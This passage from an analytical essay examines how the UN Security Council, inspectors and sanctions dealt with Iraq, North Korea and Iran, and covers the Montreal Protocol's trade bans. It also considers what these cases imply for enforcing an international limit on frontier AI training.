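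Surveys conducted after 2003 found no rise of that size. The demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that the Iraqi government had manipulated the 1999 data. The half-million figure is therefore unreliable, but sanctions did impoverish the country and leave water and sewage plants without spare parts. Researchers cannot easily separate this damage from that of the 1991 bombing. The figure weakened international support for the sanctions while it was accepted. A government under sanctions has a reason to exaggerate its people's suffering and often controls the evidence of it.

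American policy also weakened Iraq's reason to comply. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. Under Resolution 687, the ban on Iraq's exports was to end once the Council agreed that Iraq had met those obligations. Any permanent member, including the United States, could veto that decision and so prolong the ban, just as it could veto new sanctions.

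Iraq cut back its cooperation with the inspectors during 1998. In December, UNSCOM's chairman reported that Iraq was still obstructing inspections. The inspectors left, and American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days without new authorisation from the Council. Reports that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's equipment to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership further damaged UNSCOM's standing. UNSCOM never returned, and for almost four years the only UN weapons inspections in Iraq were brief IAEA visits to check stored uranium.

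In November 2002 the Council unanimously gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm. A new UN commission under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix began inspections within weeks, while the United States massed troops in the region. Iraq let the inspectors go where they asked and started destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Blix said the remaining work would take months, even if outside pressure kept Iraq cooperating.

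The United States, Britain and Spain proposed a deadline of 17 March instead. France threatened a veto, and the three governments withdrew their draft resolution without a vote. The invasion began on 20 March. American and British officials argued that Iraq's breaches of the ceasefire had revived the 1990 authorisation, but the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, later called the war illegal. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The group also concluded that Saddam Hussein had hoped to resume weapons work after sanctions ended.

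Inspections worked in Iraq because force backed them. Iraq had lost a war, could not sell its oil freely, and by early 2003 faced an army on its border. But that army was mostly American, so the United States decided how long inspections could continue. It had moved more than 200,000 troops to the region and would have had to keep them there for months while Blix finished the inspections. Neither the United States nor Britain faced a penalty for bypassing the Council, and either could have vetoed one.

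Iraq had also made its compliance hard to prove. It had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 and kept poor records, so inspectors could not confirm that all the weapons it had produced were gone. This helped the American and British governments argue that Iraq was hiding weapons.

### North Korea leaves the treaty

In April 2003 North Korea's foreign ministry said that disarming under inspection had brought war on Iraq instead of averting it. North Korea had left the NPT three months earlier, so the ministry had an obvious interest in drawing this conclusion.

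North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. IAEA tests in 1992 indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, and when the agency asked to inspect two more sites, North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the treaty. The IAEA Board of Governors reported the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider. In 1994 the United States negotiated a freeze on plutonium production. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 again announced its withdrawal. The Board reported the case again, but China and Russia opposed sanctions and the Council imposed none. It imposed its first broad sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

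North Korea tried to turn itself from a defector into a holdout by withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This failed legally because Security Council decisions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter bind states whether or not they belong to the treaty, and the Council's resolutions order North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons. A hegemon or small bloc cannot create such a legal duty.

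### The sanctions of 2006 to 2017

| Year | Main measures against North Korea |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Bans on sales of major arms, nuclear and missile goods, and luxury goods; asset freezes |
| 2009 | Wider arms ban; no fuel for ships suspected of carrying banned goods; a Panel of Experts to investigate violations |
| 2016 | Inspection of all cargo to and from the country; closure of its bank branches abroad; ban on aviation fuel |
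| 2017 | Bans on its exports of coal, iron, seafood, textiles, machinery and timber; limits on oil; all workers abroad to return by December 2019 |

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397 (2017)* was the last and strictest of these decisions. Members passed it unanimously 24 days after a long-range missile launch. It limits North Korea's imports to 4 million barrels of crude oil and 500,000 barrels of refined products a year. Suppliers of refined products must report their sales every 30 days. A UN official warns member states when the reported total reaches 75 and 90 percent of the limit, and suppliers must stop selling at 95 percent. Unreported deliveries do not count toward the limit. The resolution describes tankers transferring oil at sea and ships switching off their tracking signals. It also exempts Russian coal that passes through the North Korean port of Rajin, a concession to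 Russia, whose vote the Council needed.

The 2017 sanctions hurt North Korea, whose recorded exports fell by more than 80 percent in 2018. At a summit with President Trump in Hanoi in February 2019, North Korean leader Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle the country's main nuclear complex in return for relief from the main economic sanctions of the previous three years. Trump refused, and the talks ended without a deal.

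### Two vetoes

The Council had committed itself in Resolution 2397 to further measures if North Korea launched another intercontinental missile. According to the American ambassador, North Korea had launched six in 2022 by late May. The United States proposed cutting the crude oil limit to 3 million barrels, according to The Manila Times' *China, Russia veto US bid at UN to punish NKorea*. Thirteen members voted in favour, but China and Russia vetoed the draft. These were the first vetoes cast on North Korea, as the UN (2022) noted in its monthly review.

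According to the UN's meeting record (2022), China's ambassador argued that ten sanctions resolutions had not solved the problem and that the United States had failed to reciprocate when North Korea eased tensions in 2018. He would have accepted a statement without new penalties. Japan's representative replied that members were going back on a commitment they had made unanimously in 2017. China was right that sanctions had not stopped the programme, but its veto also showed North Korea that it could ignore the Council's warning about further launches.

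Russia's next veto, in March 2024, ended the monitoring of the sanctions. The eight members of the Panel of Experts, including one from China and one from Russia, investigated evasion and reported to the sanctions committee. The Council had to renew the Panel's mandate each year and had always done so unanimously. This time the members postponed the vote by six days to negotiate, according to Security Council Report (2024), an organisation that follows the Council's work. Supporters of the Panel offered to keep its midterm report confidential and to link the renewal to a wider discussion of sanctions. Russia wanted all the sanctions to expire after a year unless the Council renewed them. When the others refused, Russia vetoed the renewal and China abstained.

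In the UN's account of the meeting, Russia's representative called the Panel a Western weapon that published biased information about trivial matters. The American representative said Russia wanted to silence the Panel because it had begun reporting Russian violations. South Korea's representative pointed to the munitions North Korea was supplying for Russia's war in Ukraine, and compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught. The timing supports the American and South Korean explanation. Russia had voted to renew the Panel in March 2023, a year into the war but before North Korean munitions were arriving in large quantities.

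The Associated Press (2024) reported that the sanctions themselves stayed in force because they have no expiry date. Russia could end the Panel by itself, but lifting the sanctions would require a majority of the Council and the consent of the United States, Britain and France. Russia's proposed sunset clause would have let any permanent member end the sanctions with one vote.

### Monitoring by eleven states

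In October 2024 the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and five European countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to take over the Panel's work. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) describes how far states have ignored the order to send North Korean workers home by 2019. The team estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 of them still work in at least 17 countries, nearly all in China and Russia, and earned the North Korean government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Some build military drones in Russian factories. The team says the Russian government disguises workers as students by giving them student visas.

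The upper estimate of the number of workers is almost three times the lower one, which shows how little outsiders can see. The team relies on published material and information from its member governments, and acknowledges that it cannot verify every media report it uses. North Korea accused the team of fabricating its report, according to Khaleej Times' *North Korea rejects sanctions pressure, vows to defend ties with other countries* (2026). Russia had also dismissed the Panel's findings as biased, so a UN mandate might not have settled the argument. But unlike the new team, the Panel could claim to speak for the whole Council. The team's members have asked the Council to restore the Panel, in a statement reprinted in Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026).

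North Korea has other sources of income besides workers' wages. The Panel said in its last report that it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. The sanctions rely mostly on governments to stop goods, people and payments at borders and banks, and stolen cryptocurrency can avoid both.

The same governments have continued to add penalties outside the Council. In October 2026 the EU sanctioned North Koreans and Russian organisations for aiding North Korea's weapons programmes, as part of a package covering 1,569 people and entities, most of them in Russia's arms industry (Reddy, 2026, *EU sanctions North Korean, Russian targets for supporting DPRK weapons programs*). The United States and Australia also imposed new sanctions. North Korea responded that pressure would not affect its position as a nuclear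 weapons state (The Korea Times, 2026, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*).

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that North Korea had about 60 warheads in January 2026 and enough fissile material for at least 90. The estimate has doubled since 2023 (The Asia Business Daily, *President Lee*, 2026), but it is uncertain because IAEA inspectors last worked in the country in 2009. SIPRI, which publishes these estimates, adds in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that production of fissile material is accelerating. Sanctions may have slowed the programme, but they have not stopped the arsenal from growing.

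### Whether the veto is the problem

Most members supported both of the proposals that failed.

| Body and date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council, November 1990 | Authorise force against Iraq | 12 | 2 | 1 | Adopted |
| Security Council, December 2017 | Limit North Korea's oil and ban more of its exports | 15 | 0 | 0 | Adopted |
| Security Council, May 2022 | Lower the oil limits | 13 | 2 | 0 | Vetoed by China and Russia |
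| Security Council, March 2024 | Renew the Panel of Experts | 13 | 1 | 1 | Vetoed by Russia |
| IAEA Board, September 2026 | Report Iran to the Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Adopted |

Under majority voting, the Council would have tightened the oil limits in 2022 and kept the Panel in 2024. The Council can also act quickly, as it did within four days in 1990 and five days in 2006. When the permanent members agree, its 15 members can decide about as quickly as a single government. The record is therefore stronger evidence against the veto than against multilateral decisions in general.

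However, removing the veto would not have made the penalties effective. Most of North Korea's trade is with China, and nearly all its workers abroad are in China or Russia. Both countries voted in 2017 to send the workers home. The monitoring team estimates that China returned 10,000 to 20,000 between 2023 and 2025, but that about 10,000 new ones arrived in the year to January 2026. If China and Russia do not carry out sanctions they voted for, they are unlikely to carry out sanctions imposed over their objections. The other members would then also have to penalise Chinese and Russian firms, at a much higher cost.

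The founders of the UN gave the great powers a veto partly to prevent a majority from ordering action against a state strong enough to resist it. But the veto also lets permanent members protect themselves and their partners. The United States has done so too. In 1986 it vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice over its support for rebels in Nicaragua. In the 2024 debate, Russia's representative complained that the United States had used its veto four times in five months on Israel's behalf.

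North Korea also shows that a state can gain a protector after sanctions have begun. Russia voted for all ten rounds of sanctions up to 2017, then opposed monitoring of the sanctions when it needed North Korean ammunition. The United States made a similar choice when it overlooked Pakistan's nuclear programme during the Afghan war. However, the United States only had to waive its own sanctions, while Russia's veto ended a monitoring arrangement that 13 other governments wanted to keep.

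### An AI limit with two developers holding vetoes

The leading developers of frontier AI are in the United States and China, which both have vetoes on the Security Council. If the two agreed on a limit, the Council could make it binding on every other state, including holdouts, unless Russia, France or Britain vetoed it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that the major powers will reach a comparable agreement on AI before those powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

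The Security Council could not punish the United States or China for breaking the limit. Even if inspectors reported that an American or Chinese company had trained a forbidden system, the company's government would veto any penalty. The other power would have to respond on its own, for example with export controls, and each remaining country would decide for itself whether to join. An ally of either power that hosted forbidden work could expect the same protection for as long as its patron found the work useful.

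Iraq's experience of intrusive inspection applies even less to the two leading powers, because Iraq accepted it after losing a war. It could apply to a weaker state that depended on imported chips and faced a united Council, but inspectors would struggle to confirm that such a state had given up a forbidden system. Iraq could not document the destruction of weapons that filled warehouses, and a trained model is easier to hide because it fits on a few storage drives. Inspectors could count chips, as UNSCOM counted missiles, but deleting the original model would not prove that no copies remained.

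Speed would also matter more for an AI agreement, because a large training run takes months. Almost four years passed between North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT and the Council's first broad sanctions, and North Korea tested a bomb in the meantime. Penalties agreed in advance could shorten the delay, but negotiators would have to decide how long the penalties should last. The United States could withhold the promised relief from Iraq because the sanctions were open-ended, while Russia could end the Panel because its mandate needed yearly renewal. A snapback clause would avoid the veto, but it would let one member restore sanctions that the others opposed.

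The parties to an AI agreement could also adopt the IAEA Board's voting rule, which would let a majority declare a violation over American or Chinese objections. Each member could commit in advance to specific penalties after such a finding. But members could impose only the penalties they could afford against one of their largest trading partners, and inspectors would still need that country's permission to enter its data centres.

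## Sanctions, a deal and force against Iran

Iran, like North Korea, can count on Russia and China to veto new penalties in the Security Council. The United States has been able to punish Iran without a vote, because most large banks need access to the American financial system and the US government can cut off those that deal with Iran. American and European sanctions helped bring about a nuclear agreement in 2015. In 2018 the United States left the agreement while Iran was still complying, and then used the same sanctions to stop European companies from trading with Iran. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 and went to war with Iran again in 2026. As of December 2026, inspectors cannot account for Iran's enriched uranium.

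### How secondary sanctions work

Suppose a refinery in South Korea buys oil from a trader in Dubai and pays in dollars. Both companies' banks keep accounts with banks in New York, and a New York bank clears the payment by moving money from one account to the other. American law binds the New York banks, so the US government can forbid them to clear any payment involving an Iranian party. This ban is a primary sanction, which covers only business with a link to the United States.

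Secondary sanctions cover business that has no link to the United States. Under a 2010 American law, the US Treasury can order banks in the United States to close the accounts of a foreign bank that works for certain Iranian banks, even if it handles their payments in euros and breaks no law of its own country. Without those accounts, the foreign bank can no longer handle dollars for its other customers, and any bank that offered to do so on its behalf would run the same risk.

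Illustrative numbers show how two banks might weigh this.

| | Large European bank | Small regional bank |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit from Iranian customers | $20 million | $20 million |
| Yearly profit that depends on dollar access | $800 million | $5 million |
| Chance of a one-year cut-off above which it should drop Iran | 2.5% | None |

The large bank should drop its Iranian customers if it thinks the chance of losing access for a year is above 1 in 40. The small bank earns more from Iran than from dollars, so it should keep them even if a cut-off is certain. China's Bank of Kunlun resembled the small bank. The United States cut it off in 2012, but it kept handling China's payments for Iranian oil.

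The penalty on BNP Paribas showed large banks how serious the risk was. In June 2014 the French bank pleaded guilty in the United States to moving about $8.8 billion for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients, mostly Sudanese, and agreed to pay $8.97 billion, more than its profit for the previous year. New York's financial regulator also barred parts of the bank from clearing dollars for a year. BNP Paribas had broken primary sanctions, because the payments went through New York, but much of the business was legal in France. An appeal from the French president to President Obama did not prevent the penalty.

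### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how one government came to have such power over other countries' banks. Businesses tend to join the network that most others already use, so money and information come to flow through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can observe what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

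Their main financial example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a messaging system owned by a competitor in New York. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed and obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist funds. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks on the EU's orders.

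Exclusion relies on observation, which is why BNP Paribas staff had removed clients' names from payment messages so that American banks would not recognise and block the payments. The panopticon effect helps with verification, and the chokepoint effect helps with enforcement. A government that controls a hub can verify and enforce without asking an inspectorate for evidence or a council for permission.

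A government that controls a hub also needs domestic laws that let it use the hub. Farrell and Newman find that the United States can observe much of the world's internet traffic but has no comparable legal means of cutting other countries off. They expected the United States and its allies to be able to both monitor SWIFT and cut countries off from it, as long as the allies agreed with each other. The United States and its allies agreed on Iran until 2018.

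### Pressure and the deal of 2015

The IAEA's Board first reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, after inspectors found years of undeclared nuclear work. Between December 2006 and June 2010 the Council adopted four rounds of sanctions, and Russia and China voted for all of them. The sanctions covered nuclear and missile goods, arms, and named companies and banks, but left Iran free to sell its oil.

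The United States and the EU imposed their own sanctions on Iran's oil exports. At the end of 2011 Congress threatened to sanction foreign banks that paid Iran's central bank for oil, but exempted those in countries that significantly reduced their purchases. Officials reviewed the exemptions every 180 days, so the United States could bring down purchases by China, India, Japan and South Korea in stages without having to either sanction their largest banks or back down. In July 2012 the EU stopped buying Iranian oil and banned European companies from insuring the tankers that carried it. From 2013, the remaining buyers had to keep most of their payments in accounts in their own countries, and Iran could spend that money mainly on goods from the same country.

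Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. In November 2013 Iran accepted an interim agreement with the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany, followed by a full one, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent for 15 years, to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, to remove about two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and to accept wider inspections. By American estimates, the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. The other parties lifted most nuclear-related sanctions in January 2016.

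The negotiators knew that Russia or China might later block new sanctions, so they included a snapback clause, which the Council adopted in Resolution 2231. Any participant could trigger it by notifying the Council that another was seriously failing to meet its commitments under the deal. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. The clause was due to lapse in October 2025.

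### The American withdrawal and Europe's response

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the deal and ordered the American sanctions restored. He objected that its main limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. These were objections to the deal's terms, and the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying with them. France, Germany and Britain stayed in the deal. Farrell and Newman quote the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, complaining that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet".

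European companies left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total gave up its stake in a gas project worth almost $5 billion, explaining that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing and that it had $10 billion of assets in the United States. In November SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks, although this time the EU opposed the move. Washington had warned SWIFT that it could face sanctions too, and the banks that own SWIFT need dollars. The United States could therefore use its control over access to dollars to make SWIFT, a financial hub in Belgium, act against European policy.

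The EU responded in August 2018 by updating its blocking statute, a 1996 regulation that forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions and allows them to sue for damages. Each member state sets its own penalties, and Germany's maximum fine was €500,000. A fine of about $0.5 million for dropping Iran would raise the large bank's threshold in the example above from 2.5 percent to only about 2.6 percent. If the bank saw a one-in-four chance of losing dollar access for a year, the fine would have to exceed $180 million to keep it in Iran.

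A dispute over a telephone contract tested the statute. Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary cancelled services worth about €2,000 a month to Iran's Bank Melli. The group then earned about half its revenue in the United States. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company need not explain such a cancellation, but that if the evidence suggests it was obeying American sanctions, it must prove otherwise. The court also told judges to consider whether keeping the contract would cause the company disproportionate loss. Companies with large American businesses, which were the most likely to leave Iran, could use this exception.

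France, Germany and Britain also founded INSTEX, a company meant to let trade continue without moving money between Europe and Iran. European importers of Iranian goods would pay European exporters to Iran, and a matching company in Iran would arrange the same kind of payments between Iranian traders. But Iran's main export was oil, which INSTEX did not handle, so there were few Iranian exports to offset European sales. INSTEX completed one transaction, a delivery of medical goods in 2020, and its shareholders closed it in 2023. The EU had authorised its development bank, the European Investment Bank, to lend in Iran, but the bank declined because it borrowed from American investors.

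Iran kept to the limits for about a year after the American withdrawal and then exceeded them step by step. In 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent used in weapons.

### Strikes and snapback in 2025

The United States first tried to use the snapback clause in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. It argued that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members, including Britain and France, rejected this, and the UN did not restore the sanctions. The clause could overcome a veto only if other states accepted a government's right to use it.

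Five years later, the Trump administration was negotiating with Iran again. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance over uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

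In August, Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback. They had offered to postpone it if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo, but the Europeans considered this insufficient. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the earlier sanctions returned on 28 September.

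Russia and China refused to recognise the restored UN sanctions, arguing that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and skipped its dispute procedure. Russia's ambassador said members would now live in parallel realities. Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026) reports that Iran declared the deal over in October. Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, when the IAEA's Board asked for a full account of Iran's uranium, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of a later IAEA report.

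The snapback clause worked as intended, because Russia and China could not prevent the vote or its result, but it could not make them carry out the sanctions. China was by then buying about nine tenths of Iran's oil, so its refusal mattered more than the legal status of the resolutions. Russia and China rejected the 2025 snapback even though the governments that triggered it had stayed in the deal. Most of the Council had rejected an earlier attempt, in 2020, by a government that had left it.

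### War and new sanctions in 2026

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil supply had passed, and in April the United States blockaded Iranian ports. A ceasefire that month led to a memorandum of understanding in June. After talks in Switzerland, the United States and Iran disagreed about what they had settled. According to The Week's *Nuclear inspections, frozen assets, Strait of Hormuz* (2026), Vice President Vance announced that inspectors would return, while Iran said it would cooperate only within existing safeguards and its own laws. Iran also claimed to have received some frozen assets already, but the United States said their release would depend on future commitments. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026)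 reports that the memorandum soon broke down over the strait.

In August the US Treasury began Operation Economic Outcast, threatening secondary sanctions on foreigners who dealt with Iran's shipping, aviation, gold, technology and cryptocurrency sectors. According to Anadolu Agency's *What to know about US 'Operation Economic Outcast' sanctions against Iran*, officials privately gave each government a deadline to shut down particular business with Iran and said the United States would act alone if a government missed it.

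Several governments complied. According to the Treasury's account, summarised in Newsroom America's *Treasury Marks 100 Days of 'Operation Economic Outcast'* (2026), Türkiye took over a bank that the United States had sanctioned and revoked the licence of Iran's Bank Mellat, Lebanon revoked Bank Saderat's licence, and the United Arab Emirates restricted Bank Melli's branches. Iran had also fired missiles at the Emirates that month, which gave them their own reason to act.

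China refused to cooperate, according to National Herald's *US launches ‘Operation Economic Outcast’ against Iran* (2026). American administrations have generally spared the Chinese banks that handle Iranian business, apparently because they feared retaliation, according to JNS's *Treasury launches ‘Operation Economic Outcast’ against Iran* (2026). Asked why he was not imposing secondary sanctions immediately, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not want to "blow up the global financial system". In December, Treasury officials said they did not need to pursue major Chinese banks because Iran no longer had oil business with China, according to Arab News' *US Treasury says moves to isolate Iran’s economy are working*.

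The Treasury credits its sanctions campaign with halting Iran's oil trade and driving the rial to about 3 million to the dollar. The economic damage is real, but the blockade makes it hard to say how much of it the sanctions caused. Iran was still exporting around 1.5 million barrels a day in 2024 under American sanctions, mostly to small Chinese refineries that had little to lose in the United States. A naval blockade can stop shipments to such buyers even if they do not need dollars. Some fuel exports still get through, according to World Israel News' *Rubio* (2026).

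Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the IAEA Board's September vote to report Iran to the Security Council "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China hold vetoes there, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). In November Trump said the United States did not need a deal. He has put off a decision on further action until January 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January*.

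### What remains of the nuclear programme

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent before the strikes of June 2025. That would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known enrichment plants. The agency believes more than 200 kilograms of the uranium survive at one site, but it has not been able to check. It also does not know exactly where the new plant at Isfahan is or whether it contains nuclear material.

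Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026, but Iran has admitted them nowhere else. In November the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency's statement does not show that Iran is making a weapon, and Iran denies wanting one. The agency has also noted regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where it believes Iran is storing enriched uranium, according to Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

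Estimates of how far the 2025 strikes set back Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months (a leaked American intelligence assessment) to one or two years (the Pentagon). Croucher (2026), in *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*, writes that Israel and the United States believe Iran has since moved thousands of centrifuges to a tunnel complex near its Natanz plant. He argues that uncertainty protects Iran more than the rock around the tunnels does, because nobody could confirm that another strike had succeeded. The bombing destroyed centrifuges that inspectors had been able to count, and Iran responded by shutting out the inspectors who could have looked for the rest.

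### Whether only pressure brought Iran to negotiate

Defenders of the sanctions argue that Iran made concessions only when it had to. From 2006 to 2010, while it could still sell its oil freely, Iran ignored the Security Council's demands to stop enriching uranium. It signed the interim deal in 2013, after its oil exports had fallen by more than half and its voters had elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to seek relief from sanctions. On this account, a government that gave up secondary sanctions would have had to rely on the Council, which was unwilling to restrict Iran's oil sales.

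The sequence supports much of this argument, but "only" is too strong. Iran had suspended enrichment during talks with the Europeans from 2003 to 2005, before any UN sanctions, although American troops had just invaded Iraq. The United States also dropped its demand that Iran stop enriching altogether before the 2013 agreement. While the sanctions tightened, Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013.

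What happened after 2018 is stronger evidence against relying on pressure alone. The export figures below are rounded estimates, and the later ones are less certain because many tanker operators hid their ships' movements.

| Year | Penalties on foreign buyers of Iranian oil | Exports, million barrels a day | Highest enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Few | 2.5 | 20% |
| 2013 | American and European | 1.1 | 20% |
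| 2017 | None | 2.5 | Under 4% |
| 2020 | American | Under 0.5 | Under 5% |
| 2024 | American | 1.5 | 60% |

Iran sold less oil in 2020 than in 2013, but made no new deal. One explanation is that the United States was demanding more in return for sanctions relief. In 2018 it made twelve demands, including an end to all enrichment and the withdrawal of Iranian forces from Syria. Another explanation is that Iran had less reason to expect relief to last, since the United States had reimposed sanctions while Iran was complying. Both make a deal less attractive, so a government can suffer more from sanctions and still be less willing to settle.

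Iran negotiated again in 2025 under the threat of force, and it signed the memorandum of June 2026 after a war. Supporters of pressure can cite both, but neither produced a lasting agreement. Iran's foreign minister said in October 2026 that he saw no need to meet the Americans for now. The best-supported conclusion is that severe sanctions helped in 2013 because the United States offered Iran terms it could meet and relief it had reason to expect.

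### Leverage over allies and courts

In 2012 the United States used secondary sanctions to press demands that the Security Council had endorsed, and its main allies supported it. In 2018 it used them against companies from allied states, even though those states were keeping to an agreement the Council had endorsed. Both times it relied on largely the same law and the same threat of losing access to accounts at American banks. The change required only a decision by the US president, in which no other government had a vote.

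Presidents have also used financial sanctions for purposes unrelated to weapons. In 2020 the United States sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who was investigating possible war crimes in Afghanistan, including by Americans. President Biden lifted those sanctions, but in 2025 the Trump administration sanctioned eleven of the court's judges and prosecutors, mainly over its arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. One of them, the French judge Nicolas Guillou, has said American companies closed his accounts and some European banks refused to serve him, although he lives in Europe and has broken no European law.

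In July 2025 the United States also sanctioned Alexandre de Moraes, the Brazilian supreme court judge overseeing the trial of former president Jair Bolsonaro, a Trump ally. It lifted the sanctions that December as relations with Brazil improved. The case shows how sanctions on one person can become part of wider negotiations between governments.

The United States had some of this leverage before the nuclear dispute, because the dollar already dominated world trade and Washington had used financial sanctions against other countries. But the campaign against Iran and fines like the one on BNP Paribas gave banks strong reasons to check American sanctions lists routinely. Once banks do so, the US government can add a judge's name with almost no effort, so enforcing one rule made it easier to apply pressure over others.

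Frequent sanctions also give other states a reason to find alternatives to the dollar. Iran's Chinese customers have paid in yuan through banks that need few dollars, and China has built its own system for clearing yuan payments. Farrell and Newman expect established networks to withstand such efforts in the short to medium term, and Europe's experience fits this. France, Germany and Britain had the motive and the money to bypass the dollar, but their payment channel, INSTEX, had completed only one transaction after four years.

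Under an AI agreement, the United States could threaten banks that financed a forbidden data centre anywhere in the world, as well as controlling exports of AI chips. The threat would be strong against a holdout whose banks resembled the large European one in the example, but weaker against China. The United States has spared China's major banks even over Iran's nuclear programme, which it went to war to stop. The states easiest to punish would again include allies, who might be following the agreement as they understood it.

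A state would also need some assurance that compliance would protect it. Iran accepted inspectors but lost the promised sanctions relief after little more than two years, because one American president could cancel what another had agreed to. An AI agreement could tie sanctions relief to inspectors' findings and require several members to approve new penalties. But the United States could still cut off foreign banks under its own law unless Congress gave up that power, so other governments' protection from US sanctions would depend partly on American law.

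## Penalties under the ozone treaty and the money-laundering lists

The strongest evidence that many states can enforce a rule together comes from the Montreal Protocol and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members stopped trading those chemicals with states outside the treaty, and eventually every UN member joined. FATF sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Banks and investors then avoid those countries without being ordered to. Both arrangements had American and European backing from the start, and neither has penalised the United States or China. Several proposals for AI copy their design.

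### The ban on trade with outsiders

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The 1987 treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required industrial countries to stop by 1996 and developing countries to stop by 2010.

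From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. They also stopped importing products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, from non-members. The treaty required members to consider a further ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible, because customs officers cannot tell how a factory cleaned a circuit board.

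A non-member could escape the ban by keeping to the treaty's limits and reporting its data, so the ban did not punish states merely for refusing to sign.

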